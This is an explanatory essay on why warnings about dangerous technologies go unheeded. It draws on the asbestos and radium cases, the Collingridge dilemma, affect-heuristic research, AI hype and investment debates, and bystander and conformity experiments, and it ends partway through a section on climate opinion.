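# Why warnings about dangerous technologies are hard to communicate: enthusiasm, social pressure and the cost of challenging powerful interests

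## What an early warning is and where it can fail

An early warning is a statement that a technology may cause serious harm, made before anyone has shown that it does. It can be public, like a journal article or a speech, or internal, like an engineer's memo to a manager. People have given early warnings about industrial chemicals, medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Some were right and others were wrong, and it was often hard to tell which at the time.

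Asbestos, a fireproof mineral fibre, is a well-documented case of an early warning. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harmful when it hung in the air of a workroom, and that its particles looked jagged and glass-like under a microscope. In 1998 the UK government decided to ban white asbestos. By then, according to the European Environment Agency's 2001 report *Late lessons from early warnings*, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the UK, and researchers expected 250,000 to 400,000 more asbestos cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years.

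Deane's report was an early warning about asbestos. Over the following century it also became a missed warning, or false negative, which is a warning of a real danger that people with the power to act did not act on in time. A false alarm, or false positive, is a warning that led, or would have led, to precautions against a danger that was not real. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the sequel to the 2001 volume, gives the example of saccharin, an artificial sweetener that governments regulated as a precaution that later proved unnecessary.

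### Five steps from danger to action

For a warning to prevent harm, five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the danger.
2. That person believes it is real.
3. They say so plainly.
4. Their listeners believe them.
5. People with the power to act do so in time.

The social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley described a similar sequence for bystanders at an emergency. According to a CNM psychology textbook, a bystander has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, assume responsibility, know what help to give, and then step in. A bystander can often help directly, but someone who warns about a technology usually has to persuade a company or a government to act, so the warning can also fail because its listeners aren't persuaded.

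Small losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose there are five steps between a danger and a response, and each succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others. Of 100 real dangers, people notice 70, believe 49 to be real, speak plainly about 34, and convince their listeners about 24. Action follows in about 17 cases, so about five dangers in six lead to no action. For half of them to lead to action, each step would have to succeed about 87% of the time. Making one step perfect and leaving the other four at 70% raises the total only to 24%.

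These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the 70% and real steps are not independent. A glaring danger tends to pass all five, while a danger in a very profitable product may fail at several. If the same 30 dangers in every 100 failed at every step, the other 70 would get through, but if different dangers failed at each step, the five steps together could stop all 100. Expecting a later step to fail can also make an earlier one fail, since an employee who thinks nobody will listen may never speak.

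Many people may be in a position to warn about the same danger, which improves the odds that someone succeeds. If five people each had an independent 17% chance of carrying a warning all the way through, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 60%. But colleagues in one company share the same information, optimism and boss, so if one stays silent, the others probably will too.

Some warnings should fail at these steps, because some are false alarms and it is useful for listeners to doubt them. How much belief a warning needs depends on how burdensome the precaution is. The European Environment Agency illustrates this with John Snow, a London physician who investigated a cholera outbreak in 1854. Snow found that almost all of the 83 people who had died in one neighbourhood over six days had drunk from the Broad Street pump. On 7 September he recommended removing the pump's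 handle, and the authorities did so the next day.

Most of the relevant scientists disagreed with him. They thought that cholera spread through the air, and the Royal College of Physicians had called his theory "untenable". Another 30 years passed before Robert Koch announced that he had found the bacterium responsible. But if Snow was wrong, the price was some annoyed residents, and if he was right, delay would cost lives. (The outbreak was already declining when the handle came off, so the story is a better example of a sensible decision than of a dramatic rescue.)

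### The Collingridge dilemma

Few technologies are easy to withdraw once an industry depends on them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting problem of timing in 1980, and Genus and Stirling quote his original statement in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, when society could still control a technology, it knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". Collingridge also wrote that "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", a shorter version that the writer Evgeny Morozov quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

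According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, a young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only when people use it on a large scale. By then it is harder to control, because companies and customers rely on it and have reasons to defend it. The benefits also tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms are delayed and spread across everyone. When an early warning arrives, most of the people a precaution would protect therefore don't know they need it, while those who would pay for it know who they are.

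Collingridge never set out his dilemma as a formal argument, but Croy (1996) did it for him in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*. A technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when change is expensive. One of these must hold, and both are bad. The argument's weak point is that there may be a period in between, when people know enough to act and can still afford to. Early warnings matter because they can make that period start sooner, or at least stop people from wasting it.

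The historical record suggests that such periods exist. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites four decades of regulation to reject the strict form of the dilemma, which implies that societies can never control technological risks adequately. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine still burns fuel, for example, and chemists already understand its exhaust. In civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers could not reliably calculate the chance of a rare disaster, but they could build in several layers of protection, and a fairly small number of competent operators ran the systems.

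Early warning is harder when the cause of harm is newly discovered, when the risk depends on how people and governments respond to a technology, or when the technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined, as with general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who can entrench rules that do not work by acting too early or leave society exposed by waiting for conclusive data.

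Collingridge still thought there were ways to control technology. The remedies that Genus and Stirling list from his work include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that still work when someone has made a mistake, and making experts less dogmatic. All of these make it easier to respond to a warning that turns out to be right.

The dilemma explains only some of the failures, though. In its conclusions to the 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency accepted that people could not have foreseen certain harms. It counted mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, among these until 1959. But it also found many cases in which people ignored early warnings and even "loud and late" ones, by which time lack of knowledge was a poor excuse.

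### The *Late lessons* reports

The European Environment Agency, which supplies environmental information to EU institutions and member states, has published two *Late lessons* volumes that are among the fullest collections of case histories on this subject. Their design determines what readers can learn from them.

The European Environment Agency lists 14 cases in the 2001 volume: fish stocks, medical radiation, benzene, asbestos, the industrial chemicals PCBs, the ozone hole, the pregnancy drug DES, antibiotics in animal feed, acid rain, the petrol additive MTBE, pollution of the Great Lakes, the marine paint ingredient TBT, growth hormones in livestock and mad cow disease. The editors chose well-known hazards whose effects were understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. Each author answered four questions: when the first credible warning came, what regulators and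 others did about it, what the costs and benefits were, and what future decision-makers could learn.

Many of the authors had taken part in the events they wrote about. Peter Infante, who wrote the chapter on benzene, had carried out the first study to follow a group of benzene-exposed workers. The European Environment Agency told readers about this involvement and asked the authors to be as objective as possible. They knew their material extremely well, but several were describing disputes in which they had taken a side.

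The 2013 volume is much larger, with 750 pages and 20 new case studies, according to the agency's announcement in PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*. It added long-recognised hazards such as leaded petrol, mercury and tobacco smoke, and technologies whose risks were still disputed, including mobile phones, genetically modified crops and nanotechnology. It also has a chapter on false alarms, which the first volume lacked. The editors took advice on topics from an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. Outside experts reviewed the case studies.

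All 14 cases in the 2001 volume were missed warnings. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of false alarms to include alongside them, and discussed some candidates in detail, but the European Environment Agency judged that none was suitable.

A collection chosen this way cannot show how often warnings are right. The 2001 volume included hazards because their harm had already become clear. It left out warnings that came to nothing, and no one counted them. If people gave 20 warnings in total, 14 correct ones would mean that at least 70% were right, but if they gave 2,000, the share could be as low as 0.7%. The cases also cannot show which features distinguish true warnings from false ones. If companies resisted all 14, we can learn little from that until we know how often they also resist false warnings.

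A dispute about regulation suggests how much the choice of cases can matter. The political scientist David Vogel studied a set of prominent risks and concluded that Europe had overtaken the United States in precaution after about 1990. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) instead drew 100 risks at random from a list of 2,878 compiled from the published literature. It found no significant difference in average precaution between the two sides from 1970 to 2004, and only some evidence of a modest shift towards greater relative precaution in Europe since about 1990. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013), a later reply to reviewers, reported that Europe and the United States had swapped positions as the more precautionary side on just 5% of the sampled risks. It attributed the disagreement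 with Vogel mainly to differences in how the cases were selected.

The random sample had its own limits, since the list came mostly from English-language academic sources. It also measured how strict the rules were rather than whether warnings were correct, so it does not provide the count missing from *Late lessons*.

The 2013 volume of *Late lessons* contains a warning that later evidence has not so far supported, so inclusion there is not proof of danger. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed radiation from mobile phones as possibly carcinogenic, and the European Environment Agency published a chapter in the volume recommending precautions against brain tumours. Lennart Hardell, who co-wrote the chapter, led a research group whose studies had contributed to the classification. A more recent systematic review, cited in *Trends in the incidence of brain cancer*, found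 with moderate certainty that using a mobile phone probably does not raise the risk of the main brain tumours. However, *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* disputes the World Health Organization's wider set of reviews, and objects that the one on oxidative damage to cells left out most of the relevant research.

The case histories are better evidence about how warnings fail. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* quotes the agency's news release for the second volume, which described companies that hid or ignored evidence of risk and scientists who played risks down, sometimes under pressure from vested interests. Pressures like these act at different points along the five steps. Enthusiasm for a technology makes people less likely to notice a danger or take it seriously. Group pressure makes it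 harder to believe in, or mention, a danger that colleagues seem calm about. Softening makes an expert's warning less plain, so listeners can conclude that little is wrong. Retaliation discourages speech by punishing the person who spoke and showing everyone else what could happen to them. Disbelief among listeners stops a plainly worded warning before anyone with power has acted on it.

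## How enthusiasm for a technology lowers the danger people see in it

People who like a technology tend to think it is safe. Psychologists explain this with the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge something by the good or bad feelings they have about it. For example, it is hard to work out how dangerous nuclear power is, but the term brings to mind images that stir up feelings, and people can answer from those feelings at once. They judge how useful nuclear power is in the same way. People who like it therefore see it as useful and safe, while people who dislike it see it as dangerous and not much use.

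Risk and benefit often rise together in the real world. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) explains that this happens because societies seldom tolerate an activity that is both dangerous and useless, whereas a very useful one may be safe or dangerous. Yet people in surveys tend to rate vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk, and smoking, alcohol and food additives as low in benefit and high in risk.

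### Testing the affect heuristic

In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found, with American participants, that this inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit was tied to how much a person liked the activity. But the same pattern could arise without any influence from feelings, if people who are asked about an activity's risk subtract its benefits and report what is left.

Finucane and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by hurrying people. Subtracting takes thought, so time pressure should weaken the pattern if subtracting caused it and strengthen it if feelings did. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and chemical plants. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with a clock running down on the screen, and the others had no time limit.

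For each item, the researchers then calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings, which is 0 when the two have no linear relationship and −1 when one falls at a constant rate as the other rises. The correlation averaged −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the unhurried group. For chemical plants, it was −0.62 and −0.10. This supports the feelings explanation, but not very firmly, because the sample was small, the difference was statistically significant for only five of the 23 items, and the hurried students were not much faster, taking about 101 seconds to rate the whole list for risk, compared with 127 seconds for the others.

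The second experiment is more relevant to hype, meaning promotion that makes a technology's benefits look larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. More than 200 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text made no claim about benefits.

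Many people did not react, though those averages don't show it. Only half of the texts shifted the rating they were meant to shift, and when one did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time. Both changes happened in fewer than a quarter of all cases.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Praise for a technology's benefits lowered its risk rating by about 0.6 points out of ten, and a text about its dangers lowered its benefit rating by about 1.0. An advertiser can therefore make a product look slightly safer without mentioning safety. Likewise, anything that makes people dislike a technology may make it look more dangerous than it is.

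Contrary to one prediction, texts that played down the benefits did not raise the risk ratings. If this holds outside the experiment, debunking hype will not make people more alert to a danger, and someone will still have to tell them about the danger itself.

The replication confirmed the effect, but Efendic and colleagues point out that neither they nor the original experimenters showed that feelings cause one rating to influence the other. People may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

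Activities seen as more beneficial tend to be seen as less risky, even when different people rate the benefits and the risks. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, had Swedish adults rate 64 activities, from playing chess to taking ecstasy. When one group rated the risks and another rated the benefits, the correlation between the groups' average ratings was −0.86, almost the same as the −0.85 for a group that rated both. Averaging makes such correlations look stronger, and within a single person's ratings the correlation was about −0.50. A second study, of university students, linked the pattern mainly to scores on a test of cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first answer.

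Most of these participants were students or online volunteers with no stake in the technologies they rated, but experts may be susceptible too. Slovic and several co-workers found the same inverse pattern among members of the British Toxicological Society, who judge chemical risks for a living.

### How promises commit an industry

A shift of less than one point in ten can't by itself explain why an industry would ignore a warning for decades. Something else has to sustain the optimism, and sociologists have looked for it in the promises people make about new technologies. Their field, the sociology of expectations, took shape in the 2000s. Researchers formed the Expectations Network in 2002, and Borup, Brown and colleagues published a journal editorial on the field, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, in 2006.

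A new technology needs money before anyone can show that it works. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises keep investment going during this period. Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist, described a cycle in which these promises turn into requirements. Researchers promise a result, funders pay for it, companies build plans around it, and rivals start similar projects so as not to fall behind. The researchers then have to deliver, because others have staked money and careers on the promise, and whatever progress they make becomes grounds for the next promise.

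Moore's law is a familiar example of a prediction that helped to make itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chipmakers came to plan their products around this prediction, each assuming that its competitors would do the same.

Investors, suppliers, university departments and ministers who have repeated an industry's promises all have a reason to hope that a warning is wrong, and most of them cannot check. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggested that the people with the fewest doubts about a system are often managers and users who are committed to it but did not build it. The engineers who build it know its weak points, and outsiders may distrust it. If he is right, the people who decide whether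 to act on a warning may be more confident in the technology than the people who give it.

Most of this research consists of case studies, which show how promises about a technology attract money and allies but do not measure how much danger people overlook because of those promises. The experiments on affect do measure changes in perceived danger, but their participants had nothing invested in the technology. Nobody has tested whether a person sees less risk in a technology after putting money into it than before.

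### Does hype come in cycles?

The Expectations Network observes that as a field matures, its early hype often proves far out of proportion to the results. The sociologist Brown describes biotechnology as swinging between hype and disappointment, though he acknowledges that this may be an exaggeration.

Gartner, an American research and consulting company, turned this impression into a chart called the hype cycle, which its analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995. In the chart, expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations" after a technical breakthrough, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb more gradually to a plateau, where the technology is in ordinary use. Every year Gartner publishes charts that place technologies along the curve.

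Real technologies follow the hype cycle less often than its popularity suggests. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) found that the peaks and troughs for internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors differed considerably in shape. Michael Mullany, a technology investor, reviewed Gartner's charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) and found that over 50 of more than 200 technologies appeared in only one year. *The Economist* estimated in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

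The curve is also a poor guide to when people will listen to a warning, because it tracks how much they expect from a technology and leaves out how much harm the technology does. Radium was already burning people while expectations of it were still rising.

### The radium craze

Marie and Pierre Curie announced the discovery of radium in 1898. An early warning came in 1901, when Pierre Curie and the physicist Henri Becquerel reported that it burned the skin. Becquerel had found this out by carrying a tube of it in his waistcoat pocket. Doctors soon used this effect to destroy tumours, and radium's success as a cancer treatment made it easier to believe that small amounts were good for everyone.

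In the 1910s and 1920s, shops sold radium tonics, radium face creams and pottery crocks lined with radioactive ore, which customers filled with water overnight and drank from the next day. A gram of radium could cost more than $100,000, so many products contained little or none, which made them safer than the genuine ones. From 1916 the American Medical Association, concerned about fraud, would approve a device for making radioactive water only if the water was radioactive enough.

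From 1917 a company in Orange, New Jersey, later called the United States Radium Corporation, employed young women to paint watch and instrument dials with luminous paint that contained radium. The women shaped their brushes to a fine point with their lips and swallowed a little paint each time. Supervisors told them the paint was harmless. Some painted their nails and teeth with it for fun. The body stores radium in bone, much as it does calcium, and within a few years some of the women's jaws were decaying.

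Claudia Clark's *Radium Girls* (1997) describes what happened when people began to suspect the paint. In January 1923 Martin Szamatolski, a chemist whom the state's labour department had consulted, wrote that he believed radium was causing the jaw disease. The department took no effective action. In 1924 the company hired Cecil Drinker, a Harvard physiologist, to investigate, and that June he reported that radium was the likely cause. The company disputed his findings, kept the report to itself and gave the labour department a misleading version that made the workers appear to be in perfect health. Drinker published his results in 1925 despite the threat of a lawsuit. Later that year Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner, described the disease and its cause in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

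Five of the women sued, and in June 1928 the company settled, paying each of them $10,000, a $600 annual pension and medical costs. The US Public Health Service held a conference on the hazard that December. The National Bureau of Standards did not publish an exposure limit until 1941, 18 years after Szamatolski's letter and 40 years after Becquerel's burn. It judged that a worker's body could safely hold up to a tenth of a microgram of radium.

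Enthusiasm for radium helps explain why, before 1923, women who saw it advertised as a tonic were not alarmed at swallowing it, and why their supervisors could reassure them in good faith. Also, nobody yet understood what tiny amounts would do once they had settled in bone. But the company's chemists, who handled larger quantities, worked with tongs and lead screens, so its managers knew that radium needed care.

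Enthusiasm explains much less of the company's behavior after June 1924. The company had an expert report identifying the cause, and it misled the state about what the report contained. A company that believed its paint was safe might have argued with Drinker, but it would have had no need to alter his conclusions. The warning had by then passed the first three of the five steps from danger to action, and the company was blocking the fourth by controlling what the warning's audience could read.

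Radithor, a bottled radium water that William Bailey began to sell in 1925, is better evidence of enthusiasm. Unlike many of its competitors, it contained the radium its label promised. Eben Byers, a wealthy American industrialist, started drinking it in 1927 on a doctor's advice, two years after medical journals and newspapers had reported the dial painters' illness. He drank roughly 1,400 bottles. The Federal Trade Commission ordered Bailey to stop making health claims for Radithor in December 1931, and Byers died the following March. The warning had been public, but Byers and his doctor went on believing in radium. Money also played a part, since Bailey paid doctors a rebate on their orders.

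### Technological somnambulism

Critics sometimes describe this kind of enthusiasm as a trance. The best-known version comes from the American political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that new technologies settle how people live much as laws do, but without the debate that laws receive. He compared this to the American founders sleeping through the convention of 1787 and leaving the constitution to write itself. He called the condition somnambulism, or sleepwalking, and likened modern people to the sleepwalker in the 1920 film *The Cabinet of Dr. Caligari*, whom a showman hypnotises and sends out to commit murder.

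Winner (1983), in *Technologies as Forms of Life*, dropped the image of a hypnotist and wrote that people "willingly sleepwalk" through changes in the conditions of their lives. He attributed this to the mistaken beliefs that technologies are neutral tools, so that only their use matters, and that technology develops by its own logic and people can only adapt (technological determinism). The new image affects who is to blame. As Loeb points out in *Does Facebook Have Politics?*, a sleepwalker isn't responsible for what he does, whereas Winner holds that everyone who lives in a technological society shares responsibility for it.

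Winner's metaphor of somnambulism describes how people often adopt a technology without asking what it will change, but no one has measured it as an effect. He offers no scale for comparing how much societies sleepwalk, and no way to tell a sleepwalker from someone who thought about a technology and decided in its favour, or who objected and lost. Psychologists can test whether praise lowers a risk rating, but they have no clear way to test whether a society is sleepwalking.

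Peter Norton's history *Fighting Traffic* (2008) describes furious protests over pedestrian deaths in American cities in the 1920s. In 1923 Cincinnati voted on whether to require a device that would hold cars in the city to 25 miles an hour. Motoring interests campaigned against the proposal and it failed. *Technological Somnambulism*, a teaching page from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, uses the car as an example of a technology that people adopted while largely blind to its costs. Describing the public as sleepwalkers leaves out the people who saw the danger and lost to motoring interests.

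Communities can also choose their technologies deliberately. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Amish communities try out new technologies and keep those that do not divide the community. They chose a shared telephone for emergencies over one in every home, and they adopted solar power early.

### AI: investment, inevitability and "criti-hype"

The promises made about AI have attracted far more money than radium ever did. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

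Spending like this means that the promises have become requirements, as in van Lente's cycle, and that heeding a warning would be very expensive if it slowed AI down. The investors are not necessarily deluded, since they may turn out to be right about the profits.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, sustains this investment. AGI usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. To show how its promise displaces concern about harm, the institute cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt dismissed the climate damage from data centres, arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change, so the best hope is to build the AI that will. In such an argument, the promised benefit can outweigh any present harm because the benefit has no stated limit.

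AI Now Institute also objects to the argument that AGI is inevitable because, if one company doesn't build it, another will. Governments make the same argument about China. A company can be right that stopping alone would change little, but that doesn't mean nothing could change if all of them stopped or slowed down together. Determination doesn't guarantee success either. In the 1980s the US government spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative that aimed at broad advances in AI and failed to meet its own goals. Not all of the industry's leaders speak as if the pace were fixed. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of the AI company OpenAI suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improves each year, but they argued that stopping superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult.

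Critics can spread hype too. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. He argues that some critics accept a company's account of what its product can do but predict harm instead of benefits. This leaves readers more convinced that the product is powerful, while the critics neglect duller problems with technologies that people already use.

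The AI Now Institute makes much the same argument about warnings of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's future. It says these warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful and so speed up their adoption. New Lines Magazine's 2023 article *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* noted that Elon Musk was a source of both the hype and the panic, though it accepted that he might believe what he said.

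Vinsel's objection depends on the sellers' claims being false or greatly exaggerated, but AI has since exceeded many sceptics' forecasts. The AI Now Institute relayed the argument that AI can only reflect, compress and remix what people have already made, and said that advanced mathematics tests measure performance on closed-ended questions. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, earning a gold-medal score. The problems were new and required full written proofs rather than short answers.

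Other doubts remain. The AI Now Institute cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Success in mathematics does not settle whether scaling will be enough, particularly since companies have changed their methods as well as scaling up.

Vinsel gives critics good reason to check what a technology can do before warning about it. But a critic who assumes sellers are exaggerating will miss the dangers that arise only if the technology works.

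## How a calm group keeps its members calm

Someone who has noticed a danger in a technology may still do nothing if everyone else seems relaxed. Suppose an engineer sees an alarming test result, and her colleagues glance at it and go back to work. She may decide that they know something she doesn't and stop worrying, which psychologists call informational influence. Or she may stay worried but keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, which they call normative influence. Both lead her to conform to the group in what she says or does, but only informational influence changes her mind.

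Her colleagues may also be keeping quiet out of embarrassment. If most of them are privately worried, but each takes the others' silence as a sign that they aren't, the office is in a state of pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view that each believes the others don't share.

Copying calm colleagues is often sensible. If five of them have each checked the test result and found a harmless cause, the engineer should probably relax. But if they are calm only because everyone else is, their calm is no evidence about the test, however many of them there are. The remedy depends on why people are calm or silent. An anonymous reporting line may help an engineer who is embarrassed, but not one who has stopped worrying. Publishing what everyone privately thinks would end pluralistic ignorance, but if her colleagues really were unconcerned, it would reinforce the calm.

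### The smoke-filled room

*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) describes the best-known experiment on this subject. The researchers asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. A few minutes later they released white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it. When all three people in the room were real participants, someone reported the smoke in three of eight groups (38%).

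A group of three should have been more likely to report the smoke than one person alone. If each member had an independent 75% chance of reporting it, all three would fail to do so only about 1.6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), so about 98% of groups would have produced a report. The actual figure was 38%, which is what three independent people would produce if each had only about a 15% chance of reporting. Being in a group had, in effect, cut each person's chance by four-fifths. Eight groups are too few to give a precise percentage, but the gap between 38% and 98% is much too large to be luck.

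People in groups were also slower to notice the smoke. According to CNM, students who were alone noticed it in about five seconds, but in groups more than 20 seconds passed on average before anyone did. Latané and Darley thought that people around others keep their eyes on their own work to avoid staring.

Grace (2021), an essay on how groups respond to danger, quotes Latané and Darley's account of what the students who stayed put said afterwards. They had all decided that there was no fire. Many thought the smoke was steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested that it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. They did not say that they had been frightened but too embarrassed to act, and nearly all said that they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. If they were right about their own thoughts, the group had changed what they believed, and not merely what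 they were willing to say. But the results show that other people did affect them, so their accounts of their own motives are unreliable.

The smoke was harmless, so the students who ignored it were correct. The experiment therefore can't show that groups judge danger worse than individuals do. Grace suggests that people might overreact when alone, and that company might steady them. But in the groups of three real participants, nobody had any special knowledge of the smoke, so each person's calm gave the others no good reason to change their minds.

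In another experiment from 1968, Darley and Latané kept participants from seeing how anyone else reacted. Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom, and one speaker, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Among students who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. The usual explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that somebody else will act.

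If five listeners each had a 31% chance of helping and acted independently, at least one would help about 84% of the time, almost the same as the 85% for a single listener. Help would probably come later, since the average response time rose from 52 seconds to 166. In the smoke-filled room, however, adding two people halved the chance that anyone would report the danger. In these experiments, seeing other people look calm seems to have done more harm than sharing responsibility.

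### Agreeing with a group that is wrong

The smoke was ambiguous, but people sometimes go along with a group even when the right answer is easy to see. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed groups a line and asked which of three other lines matched it in length. Everyone answered aloud, and all but one were actors, who gave the same wrong answer in certain rounds. The 123 real participants gave wrong answers in 36.8% of those rounds.

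Asch also ran a version in which the actors still spoke but the participant answered in private. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, report that errors fell from 43% in public to 12.5% in private, compared with 1% among people under no group pressure. Nearly three-quarters of the effect disappeared when the group couldn't hear the answer, so participants had mostly been conforming to avoid disagreeing in public. The rest suggests that some had begun to doubt what they saw.

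Sowden and colleagues then measured both kinds of influence in the same people. Twenty-one women each judged shades of grey on a scale of about 100 points alongside three actors, who in some rounds gave answers roughly 15 points off. The women's answers moved about 4.3 points towards the actors' when given aloud and 1.5 points when typed privately. The sample was too small to establish whether embarrassment or persuasion had the larger effect, but both had some effect.

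Asch's participants had nothing to lose by being wrong, so Franzen and Mader repeated his experiment at the University of Bern and paid some participants for accuracy (*The power of social influence*, 2023). They analysed results from 202 people, each seated with five actors. Without payment, participants gave wrong answers in 33% of the rounds in which the actors did, which is close to Asch's figure. When participants earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the error rate fell to 25%.

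Participants also answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. On average, the share who said yes was 38 percentage points higher when the actors had all said yes than when they had all said no. For example, 72% wanted trade unions to have more power after the actors all said yes, compared with 29% after they all said no. These questions are closer to the engineer's situation than the line test is, because nobody can settle whether a technology is too dangerous with a simple measurement.

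Franzen and Mader point out that their participants were students among strangers, the payment was small and the questions were mild. An employee may find it easier to disagree with colleagues she knows well, or harder because she will see them again tomorrow. She may also know far more about her work than the students did about trade unions.

Raising the stakes does not reliably make people think for themselves. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment in which Robert Baron and two co-workers offered some participants $20 for doing well at an eyewitness task. The money cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. The sample was only 90 people, and other experiments with payment have given conflicting results. Still, people who badly want to be right about a hard question have a reason to rely on the group's judgment, and the risks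 of a new technology are usually hard to judge.

### When bystanders do step in

Research on bystanders began after a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and newspapers reported that 38 people had heard the attack without intervening. Later research found that story largely wrong, but the experiments it inspired have held up better. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, describes a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida in which people who were alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53% in groups.

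The effect is weaker when the danger is obvious. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined about 105 studies with more than 7,500 participants. They confirmed that people generally help less when others are present, but the difference shrank in dangerous emergencies and when the need for help was clear. Sometimes the presence of others even increased helping, for instance when the other bystanders could provide physical support. Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006), in *The unresponsive bystander*, had already suggested that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly, so they have less need to look at one another to find out what is going on.

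Bystanders to real street conflicts behave very differently from people in the smoke-filled room. In *Would I be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues used security-camera footage from Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa to measure how often bystanders intervened. At least one bystander tried to help in nine out of ten conflicts, and typically three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). The rates were similar in all three countries.

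This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, most of which measured how likely each person was to help. A crowd can make each member less likely to help and still contain somebody who steps in. If ten bystanders each had an independent 21% chance of helping, at least one would help about nine times out of ten.

The footage came from areas full of bars and nightclubs, and PsyPost's *Cross national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10 public conflicts* notes that some of the bystanders may have been drinking. People also have a reason to break up a fight together, because anyone who does it alone is more likely to get hurt. Being in a group doesn't protect someone who reports smoke in the same way.

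Most early warnings concern dangers that are ambiguous, like smoke, rather than obvious, like a street fight. The evidence is thin, the harm may be years away, and an ordinary observer can't tell whether the experts are calm because they have checked. People depend most on one another's reactions in these conditions. Once a danger is obvious, a group's calm is much less likely to stop its members from acting, but by then it is too late for an early warning.

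### Private worry about the climate

Laboratory experiments last a few minutes, but pluralistic ignorance about a risk can persist for years across a whole country. In a study published in 2022, the psychologists Gregg Sparkman, Nathaniel Geiger and Elke Weber asked a representative sample of 6,119 Americans for their own views on climate change and their estimates of what other Americans thought. Support for several major climate policies ranged from 66% to 80%, but respondents on average estimated it at only 37% to 43%. Between 80% and 90% of respondents underestimated how common concern about climate change and support for these policies were.

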